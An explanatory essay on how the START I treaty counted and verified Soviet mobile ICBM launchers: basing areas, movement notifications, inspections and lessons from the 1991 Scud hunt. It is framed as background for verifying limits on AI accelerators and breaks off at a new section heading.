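# How treaties tracked mobile ICBM launchers, and what this suggests for AI accelerators

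## Why mobile missiles were hard to count

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that can carry nuclear warheads to a target more than 5,500 kilometres away. The United States and the Soviet Union kept most of theirs in silos, concrete shafts in the ground. In the 1980s the Soviet Union also began putting ICBMs on trains and large trucks. Each truck, called a road-mobile launcher, carries one missile, raises it upright and fires it. The two governments agreed to limit these weapons in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which they signed in 1991. The United States and Russia signed a simpler successor, New START, in 2010. Under both treaties, each side had to count vehicles that the other had designed to be hard to find.

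AI accelerators, the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, are even harder to count than mobile missile launchers because they are far smaller and easier to move. If a government agreed to limit how many it held, others would need a way to check the number, as Moscow and Washington did with launchers. START I and New START provided a way to check the number of launchers, and both treaties were put into practice.

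### Silos and trucks

A silo is easy to count because it takes a long time to build and cannot be moved. Satellites can photograph the digging and the pouring of concrete, and will find the silo in the same place a year later. START I barred each side from impairing the other's satellites and other remote sensors, which arms controllers call national technical means, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's fact sheet *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022).

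The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* gives different counting rules for silos and mobile launchers. A new silo entered the count once workers had finished the excavation and poured the concrete, or twelve months after digging began if that came sooner. A new mobile launcher entered the count the moment it first left its factory, when a satellite might well have been on the other side of the Earth.

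After that, the launcher is one of several hundred trucks that look the same. If a satellite photographs a launcher near one town in March and a launcher near another town in April, an analyst cannot tell from the pictures alone whether they show one launcher or two. The analyst can count the same truck twice, or miss a truck that was under a roof or a tree on both days, and has no easy way of knowing which error is larger.

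The treaty also distinguished deployed from non-deployed missiles and launchers. A deployed launcher always counted as holding one missile. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the American government's commentary, explains that this rule prevented either side from claiming that a launcher should not count because it happened to be empty. If a crew removed the missile but kept it at the same base, it still counted as being in its launcher, so it was not counted again as a spare. Spare missiles in storage and launchers kept for purposes such as training or testing were non-deployed and did not count toward the limits on deployed forces.

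Those spares raised fears of breakout, a rapid rise above a treaty's limits. Reason's *Defense* (1993) recalls a 1988 warning from Les Aspin, then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. Aspin thought verification "an enormously difficult problem", but he saw the chief source of Soviet breakout potential in spare and test missiles that the Soviet Union could legally own. The risk is greater with mobile forces because a spare missile and a spare truck make a complete weapon that can drive away, while a spare silo missile needs a silo, and the locations of silos are known. When the Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed START I, its members agreed with intelligence officials that the United States could monitor most of the treaty well, but they listed non-deployed mobile ICBMs among the exceptions, where confidence would be less than high.

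### Hiding from an attack, appearing for a count

The American argument for mobile missiles, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Case for Mobile ICBMs* put it, was that they could survive an attack before launch. Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to threaten silos, whose locations were known, but an attacker cannot aim at a truck without knowing where it is.

The Soviet reasoning was much the same. Podvig (2021) translated an undated internal note on mobile missiles from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official, and places it around 1990. The Soviet Union then had 267 mobile ICBMs, of which 243 were SS-25s, single-warhead missiles on trucks, and 24 were SS-24s, which carried ten warheads each and rode three to a train. A full division of 36 SS-25s had a patrol area of 40,000 to 50,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Switzerland. Normally only about a fifth of the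 regiments were on patrol or in field positions. The rest stayed in shelters at their permanent bases, ready to fire from there, but would all leave in a crisis.

According to the note, mobile missiles would hit "up to 80 typical objects" in the United States after the Soviet Union had absorbed a first strike. Podvig thinks this figure probably assumes that only the missiles on patrol would survive, meaning one train with 30 warheads and about 50 SS-25s. If he is right, the mobile force's value after a surprise attack depended entirely on American satellites failing to locate about fifty trucks and one train in time. The drafters believed that better American satellites would make reliance on mobile missiles risky by about 2000.

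A mobile launcher protects its owner only as long as the adversary cannot find it, but a numerical limit on launchers means little unless the adversary can count them. A treaty that gave each side the current position of every launcher would also give it a target list, which no military would accept.

Counting mobile launchers conflicts only partly with protecting them from attack, because an attacker and a treaty monitor need different information. An attacker needs to know where nearly all the launchers are at the same moment, and the information must be recent enough that they will not have moved before the warheads arrive. A monitor needs only a total, so month-old positions, though useless to an attacker, are good enough if the monitor can be sure of counting each launcher once.

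If American satellites had photographed every SS-25 base on one clear day around 1990, with a fifth of the force away, they would have shown about 194 launchers and missed about 49. An analyst could not have told from the pictures whether 49 were away or 90. Several methods can close that gap without revealing where the missing launchers are, so the owner keeps the protection of hiding them. Monitors can count launchers as they leave the factory. Each launcher can have a declared home with a fixed number of places. The owner can also agree to show everything at a given base when the other side asks. START I used versions of all three methods, and it also confined launchers to small home sites within larger zones where they could roam.

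Counts at declared bases miss any undeclared launcher that never visits one. Opinions differed on how much that mattered. *Verifying START*, published by the Arms Control Association, confidently concluded that mobile ICBMs would be harder to count than silos would be to monitor, but that satellites, inspections and cooperative measures would together reveal any militarily significant violation. Both sides would keep such large forces that only large-scale cheating could matter. This argument is good when each side has 6,000 warheads, since a hundred hidden missiles would change little. It would be much weaker if each side had a few hundred warheads, and it does not answer the Senate committee's more modest point about how well the United States could see spares at all.

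### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds

In January and February 1991, a few months before the signing of START I, the United States and its allies searched for Iraqi missile trucks. Iraq was firing Scuds, short-range Soviet-designed missiles that Iraqi engineers had modified, at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. The missiles were inaccurate and did little military damage, but if Israel retaliated, the Arab members of the coalition against Iraq might leave it. The coalition therefore gave the hunt high priority and assigned many aircraft to it. *Scud War, Round Three* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1992) gives a total of 2,493 sorties against Scud targets.

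During the 1991 Gulf War, American forces did not know how many Iraqi missile launchers they were looking for. William Rosenau's RAND study *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (2001) reports that planners began with an estimate of 28 fixed and 36 mobile launchers, and that the Pentagon later concluded the mobile figure was probably too low. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the campaign, told reporters on 20 January that it made little sense to send ground troops after "nine, maybe ten trucks". A senior Defense Intelligence Agency official said afterwards that there had been no accurate accounting of the number of mobile launchers or their bases.

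Iraq used only its mobile launchers. The fixed sites that coalition aircraft hit on the first night were decoys, and the trucks had already dispersed. Their crews hid in gullies, culverts and highway underpasses, or in pens along the roads of western Iraq. They disguised some supply vehicles as civilian buses and set out decoy launchers, some made in East Germany. Soviet crews took up to 90 minutes to set up and fire this type of missile. Coalition planners did not know that Iraqi crews had cut that to under half an hour.

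Since finding a launcher before it fired was so hard, aircraft circled over suspected areas and waited for the flash. This put them in a race against simple geometry. The Pentagon reckoned that a launcher could be five miles from its firing point within ten minutes, and a circle with a radius of five miles covers about 78 square miles. The area grows with the square of the delay:

$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

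where *v* is the launcher's speed and *t* the time since the launch. At the same speed, a delay of 50 minutes gives a radius of 25 miles and an area of nearly 2,000 square miles. (Real launchers keep to passable ground, so the true area is smaller, but it grows in the same way.) Fifty minutes is a realistic delay. According to Rosenau, British special forces who had a launcher in view and called for an air strike waited at least that long for the bombs.

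Even to a pilot in the right place, a Scud launcher looked much like any other truck on the infrared and radar screens of the time. Rosenau cites 42 occasions on which pilots saw a mobile launcher with their own eyes, but they could locate it precisely enough to release a weapon in only eight cases.

Claims about how many mobile launchers had been destroyed in Iraq shrank after the 1991 Gulf War. Senior American special forces officers first said that their teams in western Iraq had accounted for as many as a dozen. In November 1991, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts compared pilots' reports with the available imagery and gun-camera film in *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM*, and concluded that many of the reported kills were vehicles that merely resembled launchers. In June 1992, Pentagon spokesman Pete Williams conceded that there was no accurate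 count of the launchers destroyed. United Nations inspectors, who had gone through Iraq's missile sites on foot, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they had no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed even one. The Air Force's own Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993) said that "a few" might have been destroyed, but found no indisputable proof that aircraft had hit any.

Defenders of the campaign then shifted their argument from launchers to the rate of missile launches. Iraq fired 33 missiles in the first week, or 4.7 a day, and 55 in the remaining 36 days, or about 1.5 a day. The hunt may have contributed to this drop. The Defense Intelligence Agency analysts thought it had, though they did not call the numbers conclusive, and they noted that a shrinking share of the launches came from western Iraq, where the hunt was most intense. Rosenau is more doubtful. The rate of fire rose again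 in the last week of the war. After the first week, Iraq also fired at about the same rate from the south, where no special forces were on the ground, as from the west, where they were.

*Monitoring Road-Mobile Missiles Under START* (Jermano and Springer, 1993) looked to the Gulf War for lessons about treaty monitoring. The failure to destroy Iraq's launchers is the most quoted part of the story, but it is the least relevant to monitoring a treaty. Aircrews needed launcher positions that were only minutes old, and Iraq was under attack, had declared no bases, and had accepted neither inspectors nor a ban on concealment. A treaty monitor in peacetime has months to work with and can insist on rules that make the job easier. If anything, the failed hunt was reassuring for states that owned mobile launchers, since it suggested that they could let others count their launchers and still keep them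 safe from attack.

The bad estimates are much more relevant to treaty monitoring. Before the war, American intelligence tried to count Iraq's launchers, as a treaty monitor would, using only satellites and other remote sources, and got the number wrong. The inspectors who came later also had difficulty. By one count, Iraq still had 12 launchers of the Soviet type and seven of its own, but another put the total at ten. Subtracting 19 from the prewar estimate of 36 would not give a reliable figure for losses, because nobody trusted the 36. Estimates of the remaining missiles also differed. General Colin Powell cited an analysts' figure of at least 250, while UN inspectors had evidence of at least 137. Their spokesman, Timothy Trevan, admitted that they could not know whether Iraq was holding undeclared missiles and had to assume that it was. Even with free access to a defeated country, inspectors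 lacked a starting figure they could believe. START I's factory counts and data exchanges were meant to supply one.

Before the war, the Defense Intelligence Agency had drawn arcs of 580 to 620 kilometres around Iraq's likely targets, because a Scud had to be within that distance to reach them. This reduced the area to be searched. By the end of the first week, analysts could see that the Iraqis were firing from a fairly small number of "launch baskets". These were still too large for aircraft to search in time, but knowing which areas to search is a large part of counting launchers, and a treaty can fix those areas by agreement so that analysts don't have to infer them. The agency expected its lessons to apply to Soviet mobile ICBMs as well.

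### From a proposed ban to a limit

A ban on mobile ICBMs is simpler to verify than a limit, because one clear photograph of a launcher proves a violation. If some launchers are allowed, the one in the photograph may be permitted, so the monitor has to establish that the total is too high. The United States had tried a ban before, in a protocol to the 1979 strategic arms treaty SALT II that prohibited deploying mobile ICBM launchers and testing ICBMs from them. But SALT II never entered into force, and Podvig points out that the protocol would have expired at the end of 1981 anyway. The Soviet Union went ahead with the SS-25 and the SS-24.

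In the START talks, the United States again proposed a complete ban on mobile ICBMs, but it also wanted two of its own: a version of the large MX carried on trains, and the small Midgetman carried on hardened trucks. By June 1989 a bargain was taking shape, described in a critical Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *Mobile Missile Deal Is Shot Full of Holes*. The administration would provide almost $1 billion more for Midgetman over four years, Congress would fund both missiles, and the administration would then drop the ban and propose limits on mobile missiles, with schemes for verifying them. The piece said the compromise made no sense as budgeting, strategy or arms control. The United States did drop the ban, and START I permitted mobile ICBMs. Neither American mobile system entered service, so in practice the rules for mobile launchers applied to Soviet, and later Russian, ones.

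By then negotiators could build on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20, which was also road-mobile. Most American arms control proposals since 1945 had included some kind of inspection, but very few treaties before this one had kept it, because it was so intrusive. *An Assessment of the Utility of On Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, written before the treaty was complete, attributes a revival of American interest in on-site inspection to distrust of Soviet compliance and the ambition to reduce missiles and mobile launchers. The Pentagon set up the On-Site Inspection Agency to carry out the inspections. The agency's official history credits the treaty with introducing on-site inspection to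 American and Soviet arms control, along with portal monitoring, in which foreign monitors permanently watch a factory's exits.

The SS-25 was an ICBM, so the INF Treaty did not ban it, but its first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20, and a factory or base that handled SS-25s could have concealed SS-20s. The treaty therefore applied some checks to the SS-25 as well. American monitors were stationed at the gate of the plant in Votkinsk that assembled it. Up to six times a year, the United States could also ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs at an SS-25 base and move the loaded launchers outside, where satellites could see them. In 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, studied the INF experience for lessons that might help with START.

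The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I on 31 July 1991, but the treaty entered into force only in 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up. It expired on 5 December 2009, as the Congressional Research Service records in *The New START Treaty* (2022). Article II limited each side to 6,000 warheads seven years after entry into force, with no more than 1,100 of them on deployed mobile ICBMs. These limits counted the warheads that the treaty attributed to each type of missile, so an SS-25 counted as one and an SS-24 as ten.

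The treaty set interim ceilings for delivery vehicles, for all warheads and for ballistic missile warheads. It set none for warheads on mobile ICBMs, because neither side exceeded the final limit of 1,100 when it signed. According to the Kataev note, Soviet mobile missiles carried 483 warheads, which left room for another 617 SS-25s, more than twice as many as the Soviet Union had. The limit on mobile ICBMs therefore required no cuts. Monitors had to be able to notice growth, and adding that many missiles would have meant hundreds of new trucks leaving a factory.

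## Restricted areas and deployment areas

Once a road-mobile launcher had left its factory, Article VI of START I governed where its owner could keep it and how far it could drive. The negotiators assigned each launcher a small restricted area around its base and a larger deployment area where it trained, and set different conditions for leaving each.

### The home site

The tight boundary enclosed a restricted area, the only place a party could base its deployed road-mobile launchers. The United States later alleged that Russia had based launchers elsewhere. Under the treaty text published by the U.S. State Department, a restricted area could cover at most five square kilometres. If it was round, a person could walk across it in half an hour. Restricted areas could not overlap, and each could hold at most ten deployed launchers, all for the same type of missile.

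The limit of ten applied to launchers "based or located" in the area, so an owner could not declare ten launchers at a site and then park five more from elsewhere beside them. The one-type rule had little effect in 1991, when the SS-25 was the only ICBM that either side carried on trucks, but it would keep sites easy to count once a successor entered service.

Article VI also limited the capacity of the buildings where SS-25s spent most of their time. The treaty called these buildings fixed structures, and the US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions* describes each as a "unique structure" that can contain road-mobile launchers. Together, the fixed structures in a restricted area could have room for no more launchers than the owner had declared there. If the owner had declared nine launchers and all nine were inside, a tenth would have to stand outside.

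The shelter rule works only when the launchers are at their base. Around 1990, a fifth of the force was normally away, which would leave about seven empty berths in a division of 36 launchers. Seven undeclared launchers could use those berths as long as seven others were always away. The division could then keep 43 launchers with only 36 berths, and satellite images would never show an unsheltered launcher at the base. START I needed inspections and open displays to detect such a scheme.

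### The country around it

Each restricted area had to lie inside a deployment area of at most 125,000 square kilometres, slightly smaller than England. Deployment areas could not overlap either, and each could contain only one base for road-mobile ICBMs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* describes such a base as an area with one or more restricted areas and one maintenance facility.

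The limit of one base per deployment area did not require either side to change its plans, since neither intended to put two in the same area. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* calls the prohibition the simplest way to avoid hypothetical questions about which base a launcher belonged to. With two bases in one area, a launcher on a forest road might have come from either, and the owner could have explained extra launchers at one base by saying they belonged to the other. With only one base, the number of deployed launchers in the area could not exceed the number declared for that base, except for any the owner had reported as moving in from elsewhere.

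Each side also had to reveal more about its restricted areas than about its deployment areas. Under the rules for site diagrams, which the Federation of American Scientists has posted, the owner had to draw the roads that connected the shelters in a restricted area. A deployment area required no diagram, only the coordinates of points that were joined by straight lines to form the boundary. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping coordinates and diagrams from the public, so the two governments exchanged them in a separate agreement. American planners therefore knew where every SS-25 was based, but the treaty did not help them find missiles that had left their restricted areas.

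Inspection rights followed the same division. The treaty gave each side the right to check declared data at "facilities", a term defined to include restricted areas but not deployment areas. Inspectors could use this right to count launchers at the home site, but not to search the surrounding forest.

### When a launcher could leave

A launcher needed one of a short list of reasons to cross either boundary.

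| Type of movement | Could leave the restricted area | Could leave the deployment area |
|---|---|---|
| Routine movement | Yes | No |
| Exercise dispersal | Yes | No |
| Relocation | Yes | Yes |
| Operational dispersal | Yes | Yes |

A routine movement had to be for training, maintenance or testing, and had to begin and end at the same restricted area. The only other declared facility the launcher could visit on the way was its own base's maintenance facility. A trip that ended at a different restricted area counted as a relocation, which required notices and was subject to limits on time and numbers. An owner therefore could not use training to move launchers between sites without notice while inspectors were on their way.

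Article VI put no limit on how many road-mobile launchers could be on routine movements at once. According to the American commentary, this was because they had to stay inside their deployment areas anyway. An owner could lawfully send out every road-mobile launcher it had on the same day, and satellite images of the restricted areas would then show only empty sites. The other side knew how many launchers could be in a restricted area, but the owner decided how many were there on a given day.

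### The geometry

The larger area could be 25,000 times the size of the smaller. As a circle, a deployment area of the maximum size has a radius of

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{125{,}000}{\pi}} \approx 200 \text{ km}$$

while a circular restricted area has a radius of about 1.3 kilometres.

A force of 288 launchers, a number chosen only for illustration, would need at least 29 restricted areas at ten launchers each. Together these would cover at most 145 square kilometres, about the same as a square 12 kilometres on a side. If the launchers were in eight divisions of 36, each with its own base, each division would need four restricted areas, so the force would need 32, covering up to 160 square kilometres. Its eight deployment areas could cover a million square kilometres. The force could therefore hide in an area 6,250 times as large as the one where it is counted. The ratio between a single deployment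 area and a single restricted area is higher, at 25,000, because each division has one deployment area but four restricted areas.

The gap matters a great deal to an attacker. Suppose that one nuclear warhead could wreck any truck within five kilometres. Thirty-two warheads would then be enough to destroy everything at home in 32 compact restricted areas. Each warhead would cover about 79 square kilometres, so blanketing a single deployment area of the maximum size would take about 1,600, and all eight would take about 12,700, more than twice the 6,000 that START I allowed each side. The real patrol areas were smaller, at 40,000 to 50,000 square kilometres for a full division, but covering eight of those would still take between 4,000 and 5,100 warheads. (The radius of five kilometres is an assumption, and these figures change with its square.)

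The treaty's maximum deployment area was at least two and a half times the area a Soviet division used, so the limit did not force the Soviet Union to patrol less widely.

The limit was generous, but it still helped the other side count launchers. It would have helped much less in destroying them, because an attacker has less time to search than a treaty monitor. A truck that leaves the middle of a deployment area at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 5,000 square kilometres after one hour, and needs five hours to reach the edge. An attacker who has to strike within those five hours gains nothing from the boundary, because the truck could not have got past it in that time anyway. After a full day at the same speed, a truck with no boundary could be anywhere within nearly three million square kilometres. A monitor works over weeks or months, so the boundary greatly reduces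 the area it has to search, to 125,000 square kilometres.

### A launcher in the wrong place

The area rules restored some of the simplicity of a ban, under which a single photograph can prove a violation. Eight deployment areas of the maximum size would have covered less than 5 percent of the Soviet Union's territory of about 22.4 million square kilometres. In nearly all the rest of the country, a deployed SS-25 launcher was allowed only if it was relocating or the Soviet Union had dispersed its forces in a crisis.

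Suppose an American satellite photographed an SS-25 launcher 600 kilometres from the nearest deployment area. Analysts would look for a notice of relocation or operational dispersal. They would also have to consider that the launcher might be non-deployed. Empty launchers could be at factories, repair and storage sites, test ranges and a few other kinds of declared facility, or in transit between them for up to 30 days. If none of these explained the photograph, analysts would have grounds to allege a violation without knowing how many launchers the Soviet Union had.

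The American commentary does not discuss this case, but it takes the same approach to the first-stage rocket motors of mobile ICBMs. The treaty confined these motors to listed sites, and the commentary states that a single one found anywhere else would be a violation.

A photograph of a launcher supports a presumption of violation but may not prove one, because a party could legally keep an inert training model of a missile at an undeclared site. Satellite images could not show whether a launch canister, the tube in which Soviet mobile missiles travelled, held a model or a real missile. According to the American commentary, the worried side could raise such a case in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the two countries' forum for treaty questions, and the owner would be expected to try to settle it, perhaps by offering a special visit. Full-scale dummies of the launchers themselves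 were less of a problem, because START I required them to look different from real launchers when seen from above.

These rules did not make it easier to find a launcher hidden in a barn at an undeclared location. But its crew could not take it onto the roads to train without risking a photograph that Moscow would have to explain.

A launcher on the road inside a deployment area was not presumed to be a violation, because the treaty allowed it to be there. This made deployment areas the natural place to keep undeclared launchers. The monitor's main problem became confirming, area by area, that the launchers in restricted areas and those on the road together did not exceed the declared number, more than searching the whole Soviet Union.

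### A hundred kilometres from the spares

Article IV of the treaty required each party to keep its factories, repair sites and storage sites for a given type of missile at least 100 kilometres from any deployment area for the same type. The same distance applied to sites where crews loaded missiles onto launchers outside a base and to sites where workers destroyed missiles.

The main purpose, according to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, was to hinder rapid reload. If a spare missile is close by, a launcher can fire again, and a limit on launchers no longer limits how many missiles a side can use in a war. START I banned rapid reload outright and defined it, for a mobile launcher, as reloading in less than four hours.

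A hundred kilometres does not make that impossible. A truck averaging 25 kilometres an hour would cover the distance in four hours, and one averaging 40 would have an hour and a half left for loading. But the rule meant that the spare missile had to travel on a public road, outside the deployment area, before it could reach a launcher. To load a missile in the field, crews also needed a special vehicle called a transporter-loader. Each deployment area could have only two of these for each type of missile, so a division of 36 launchers would have had to queue for them.

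The treaty measured the distance from the edge of the deployment area, so a party that drew a larger area had to put its missile storage sites further away. If the area was a circle of the maximum size, no storage site for that type of missile could lie within 300 kilometres of the centre. The rule was looser for factories, repair sites and storage sites that handled the launchers. For these, the party measured the 100 kilometres from the base, so a launcher repair shop could sit well inside a deployment area. The difference makes sense if the worry is reloading, because an empty launcher nearby cannot help reload one that has just fired.

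Test ranges and space launch sites also had to be 100 kilometres from any deployment area. These sites could lawfully hold many missiles, and without this distance, according to the American commentary, the limits on spares at bases would have been "severely undercut". Training facilities could hold up to 40 real launchers but no real missiles, so they had to be 100 kilometres from any test range.

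The negotiators made exceptions for existing facilities. Two Soviet storage sites, at Khrizolitovyy and Surovatikha, could stay where they were, although they were too close to deployment areas for the missiles they stored. So could the training facility at Plesetsk, which was too close to a test range. The minimum distance also applied only between facilities for the same type of missile, so a store for one type could stand next to launchers for another. This was a smaller loophole than it seems, because launchers could not fire a different type of missile without conversion.

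### Permission to hide

Article IX prohibited concealment that would impede the other side's satellite checks on compliance, but it exempted shelters that protected weapons from the weather and "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas". An SS-25 crew could therefore park under trees or camouflage netting anywhere in its deployment area without breaking the treaty.

The American commentary repeats the exception without explaining it. Presumably the Soviet Union would not have accepted limits that kept it from hiding its mobile missiles. At test ranges, where missiles did not have to survive an attack, the ban on concealment applied in full, and a party could not hide a missile, its launcher or the link between them.

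The exception weakened verification because it applied where launchers were most likely to be. It covered the base as well as the land around it, so on an ordinary day a satellite might see only roofs, even within the five square kilometres of a restricted area. The owner could also send any number of launchers out on routine movements, so the area limits did not make it possible to count launchers by satellite alone. For a count, the owner had to open the roofs on request or let inspectors in.

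### Missile trains

For trains, the negotiators kept the small home site but dropped the outer boundary. Each side could have up to seven rail garrisons. A garrison could have at most two entrances, five parking sites and as many shelters as it had declared trains, and none of its track could be more than 20 kilometres by rail from an entrance. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a rail shelter could be longer than one train, provided that it never held more than one. For trucks, the treaty limited the shelter space itself. Trains on routine movements had no deployment area and could use the national rail network, so the treaty allowed no more than half of all deployed rail-mobile launchers to be on such movements at once, a limit it did not set for trucks. For the 24 launchers that the Soviet Union had around 1990, this meant 12 launchers, or four trains. All trains carrying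 a given type of missile also had to have the same standard make-up, which made them easier to recognise. The garrisons still led to disputes. The US State Department's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002) record that the United States dropped its questions about the rail base at Bershet' only after an understanding about spurs of track that were missing from the site diagram.

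## Notices of movement and dispersal

An American analyst who saw an SS-25 launcher far from any deployment area needed to know whether its journey was permitted. START I therefore required each side to notify the other of certain movements, some before the launchers left and some only after they arrived. Other movements required no notice.

The notices went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two offices in Washington and Moscow that stayed in contact around the clock. The receiving office had an hour to confirm that a notice had arrived. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, which reproduces the American government's commentary, the notices were meant to help each side understand what its satellites detected and to help it prepare inspections. A notice proves little by itself, because the owner of the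 launchers writes it. But the owner risks being caught if it sends a false notice, because it does not know what the other side's satellites have photographed.

The US State Department's *Protocol on Notifications* lists 17 kinds of movement notice, some of them for bombers, and a separate set for operational dispersals. The treaty's articles limit how long most movements could last and how many launchers could take part. The main rules for mobile missiles and their launchers were these:

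| Movement | When the owner gave notice | What the notice contained | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine movement by truck | Never | Nothing | Inside the deployment area; any number of launchers |
| Routine movement by train | At least 24 hours before departure; within 24 hours of return | Number of launchers, garrison, date | Half of deployed rail-mobile launchers at once |
| Relocation of road-mobile launchers | At least 24 hours before departure; within 48 hours of arrival | Before: number, origin, destination, date. After: dates, missile identifiers, positions along the route outside the deployment area | 25 days; 15 percent of launchers or five, whichever is greater, at once |
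| Transit of non-deployed items | Within 48 hours of completion | Number and type, origin, destination, dates, mode of transport, missile identifiers | 30 days |
| Exercise dispersal | Within 18 hours of the start; within 8 hours of the end | Start: bases, date and time. End: date and time, launchers not yet back | 30 days; twice in two calendar years |
| Operational dispersal | Within 18 hours of the start; at the end, with no deadline | Start: date, time and reasons. End: date and time | None |

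### Routine movements

A road-mobile launcher could go on a routine movement without any notice to the other side. But the owner of a missile train had to give notice at least 24 hours before the train left its garrison on a routine movement, and again within 24 hours of its return. The American commentary goes through all 17 paragraphs on movement, and none of them covers routine movements of road-mobile launchers.

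According to the commentary, the notices for trains existed because no more than half of a side's deployed rail-mobile launchers could be on routine movements at once. The other side could check this only if it knew how many were out, so each notice gave the number of launchers leaving or returning, and analysts could keep a running total. If a side had 24 deployed rail-mobile launchers and its notices showed nine away, one more train of three would bring it to the limit. Launchers on trucks had no such limit, so there was no total to check.

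There may have been a second reason, though it does not appear in the commentary. The running total for trains also showed how many launchers were still in their garrisons, at locations the other side knew. With the same notices for trucks, Washington would have known every day how many SS-25s were in garrison, and an attacker could have waited for a day when few were away. The Soviet Union accepted this risk for its trains, which carried only a small part of its mobile missiles.

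The notices for trains also covered their composition, which was normally standard but could change during a journey. The country that owned the train reported each change afterwards, giving the date, the stretch of track and the number of launchers. An analyst could then match an old photograph of an unusual train to a declared one.

### Relocations

A relocation was a one-way move of a deployed launcher and its missile, for example from one base to another. At least 24 hours before departure, the owner had to report the number of launchers, their origin and destination, and the departure date. A fuller report, due within 48 hours of arrival, included each missile's unique identifier, which the US State Department's *Annex 6 Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines as a production number that never repeats. For any part of the route outside the deployment area, the owner also had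 to list where each launcher had been, with a date and time, at least once every four days.

Suppose three launchers left on 1 June for a base in another part of the country. The owner had to give notice by 31 May, and the launchers had to arrive by 26 June. If they took the full 25 days, the final report was due by 28 June.

Without the list of positions, the owner could have used that one relocation to explain sightings of launchers across much of the country for most of June. Analysts could compare the list with photographs they already had. Suppose the list placed all three launchers near one town at noon on 9 June, and a satellite photographed a launcher 900 kilometres away at noon on 10 June. A truck averaging 40 kilometres an hour would have had to drive for 22 and a half of those 24 hours, so analysts would have good reason to suspect a fourth launcher. The owner could not easily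 adjust the list to prevent this, because it did not know which photographs the other side had.

The delay protected the launchers because, by 28 June, a position from the first four days of the journey was more than three weeks old and useless for targeting. A monitor could still use it to check a photograph. The advance notice revealed the destination, but the other side already had the coordinates of every base.

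The owner could correct a relocation notice up to 12 hours before the scheduled date. If the date moved by more than four days, the owner had to send a new notice, again with 24 hours' warning. An owner therefore could not announce a relocation, leave the launchers where they were, and use the old notice to explain a sighting weeks later.

Article VI also limited how many road-mobile launchers could be away from restricted areas for relocation at any one time. For a force of *n* deployed launchers, the maximum was

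$$m = \max(0.15\,n,\ 5)$$

rounded down to a whole launcher. A force of 288 could have 43 launchers relocating at once. This is more than a full division of 36, so an entire division could change bases in one go.

For a force of 20 launchers, 15 percent is only three, so the minimum of five applied, which is a quarter of the force. In a force this size, nine launchers leaving one restricted area would have to move in two groups, and the moves could take up to 50 days.

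The minimum of five presumably kept small forces from being stuck in place, since the percentage alone would not have let an owner with six launchers relocate even one. But it also made the rule looser as a force shrank. An owner with ten launchers could have half of them on the road between bases, even though a single hidden launcher would matter far more in a force of ten than in a force of 288.

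The limit applied to the number of launchers away at the same time, and Article VI did not cap the number of relocations in a year. If the larger force always had 43 launchers on the road and every trip took 25 days, it could complete 14 rounds a year, or 602 relocations, which is more than two for every launcher it owned. The rule let the owner rearrange its force but kept most launchers in a known deployment area at any given moment.

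Launchers could also relocate to a test range, where the owner could either keep counting a launcher as deployed or count it as a test launcher, which fell under a separate limit. A launcher still counted as deployed could stay for at most 45 days, and no more than three such road-mobile launchers could be at one range at the same time. Without these limits, a test range could have served as an extra base.

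### Spares in transit

Non-deployed missiles and launchers moved under looser rules. A one-way trip between declared facilities counted as a transit, which Article IV limited to 30 days. The owner didn't have to give notice until 48 hours after the trip ended, so the other side might not learn of it until 32 days after it began.

Some satellite photographs were therefore hard to judge. A deployed launcher photographed on a long peacetime road journey outside its deployment area was suspicious at once if no relocation notice had arrived, because the notice should have come already. But an empty launcher might be on a lawful transit that its owner did not yet have to report. Analysts might have to wait a month to find out, and by then the launcher might be under a roof, where satellites could not see it.

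The treaty required less warning for spares than for deployed launchers, which is odd because spares were the main source of breakout potential. The negotiators seem to have relied on checks at both ends of the trip. A spare had to travel from one declared facility to another, and the notice listed both facilities, the dates, the mode of transport and each missile's identifier. Inspectors could later look for the same missile at its destination, but they could not rule out that a spare missile and a spare launcher had been brought together along the way.

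### Exercises

A mobile force has to practise leaving its bases quickly. START I allowed this through exercise dispersals, in which many launchers could leave their restricted areas together. The launchers still had to stay inside their deployment areas unless they were relocating.

The owner could wait up to 18 hours after an exercise began to announce it, with the bases involved and the date and time. By then a truck could easily have reached any part of its deployment area. Major bomber exercises, by contrast, required 48 hours' advance notice under START I, in addition to the 14 days' notice required by an earlier agreement. The sources do not explain the difference, but advance notice would have let the other side watch the trucks leave and try to follow them, which would have defeated the purpose of the exercise.

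Each exercise could last at most 30 days, and a side could hold no more than two in any period of two calendar years, so exercises could take up at most about 8 percent of the time. Launchers already out on routine movements from the bases involved became part of the exercise when it began, but relocating launchers did not, so their owner still had to report their arrival.

During an exercise, the other side could not carry out its ordinary inspections at the bases involved or ask for open displays there. A party could therefore be tempted to start an exercise when inspectors were about to arrive. Article XIII prevented this by barring exercises from any base that inspectors had already chosen for an ordinary inspection until the inspection was over. It also barred exercises during the first round of inspections after the treaty entered into force, and from new bases until inspectors had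 visited or had let their chance to do so lapse.

The ban on choosing a base for inspection began when the owner gave notice, which could be up to 18 hours after the exercise started. An owner that waited that long risked having inspectors name one of the bases while its launchers were already on the road.

### Counting after an exercise

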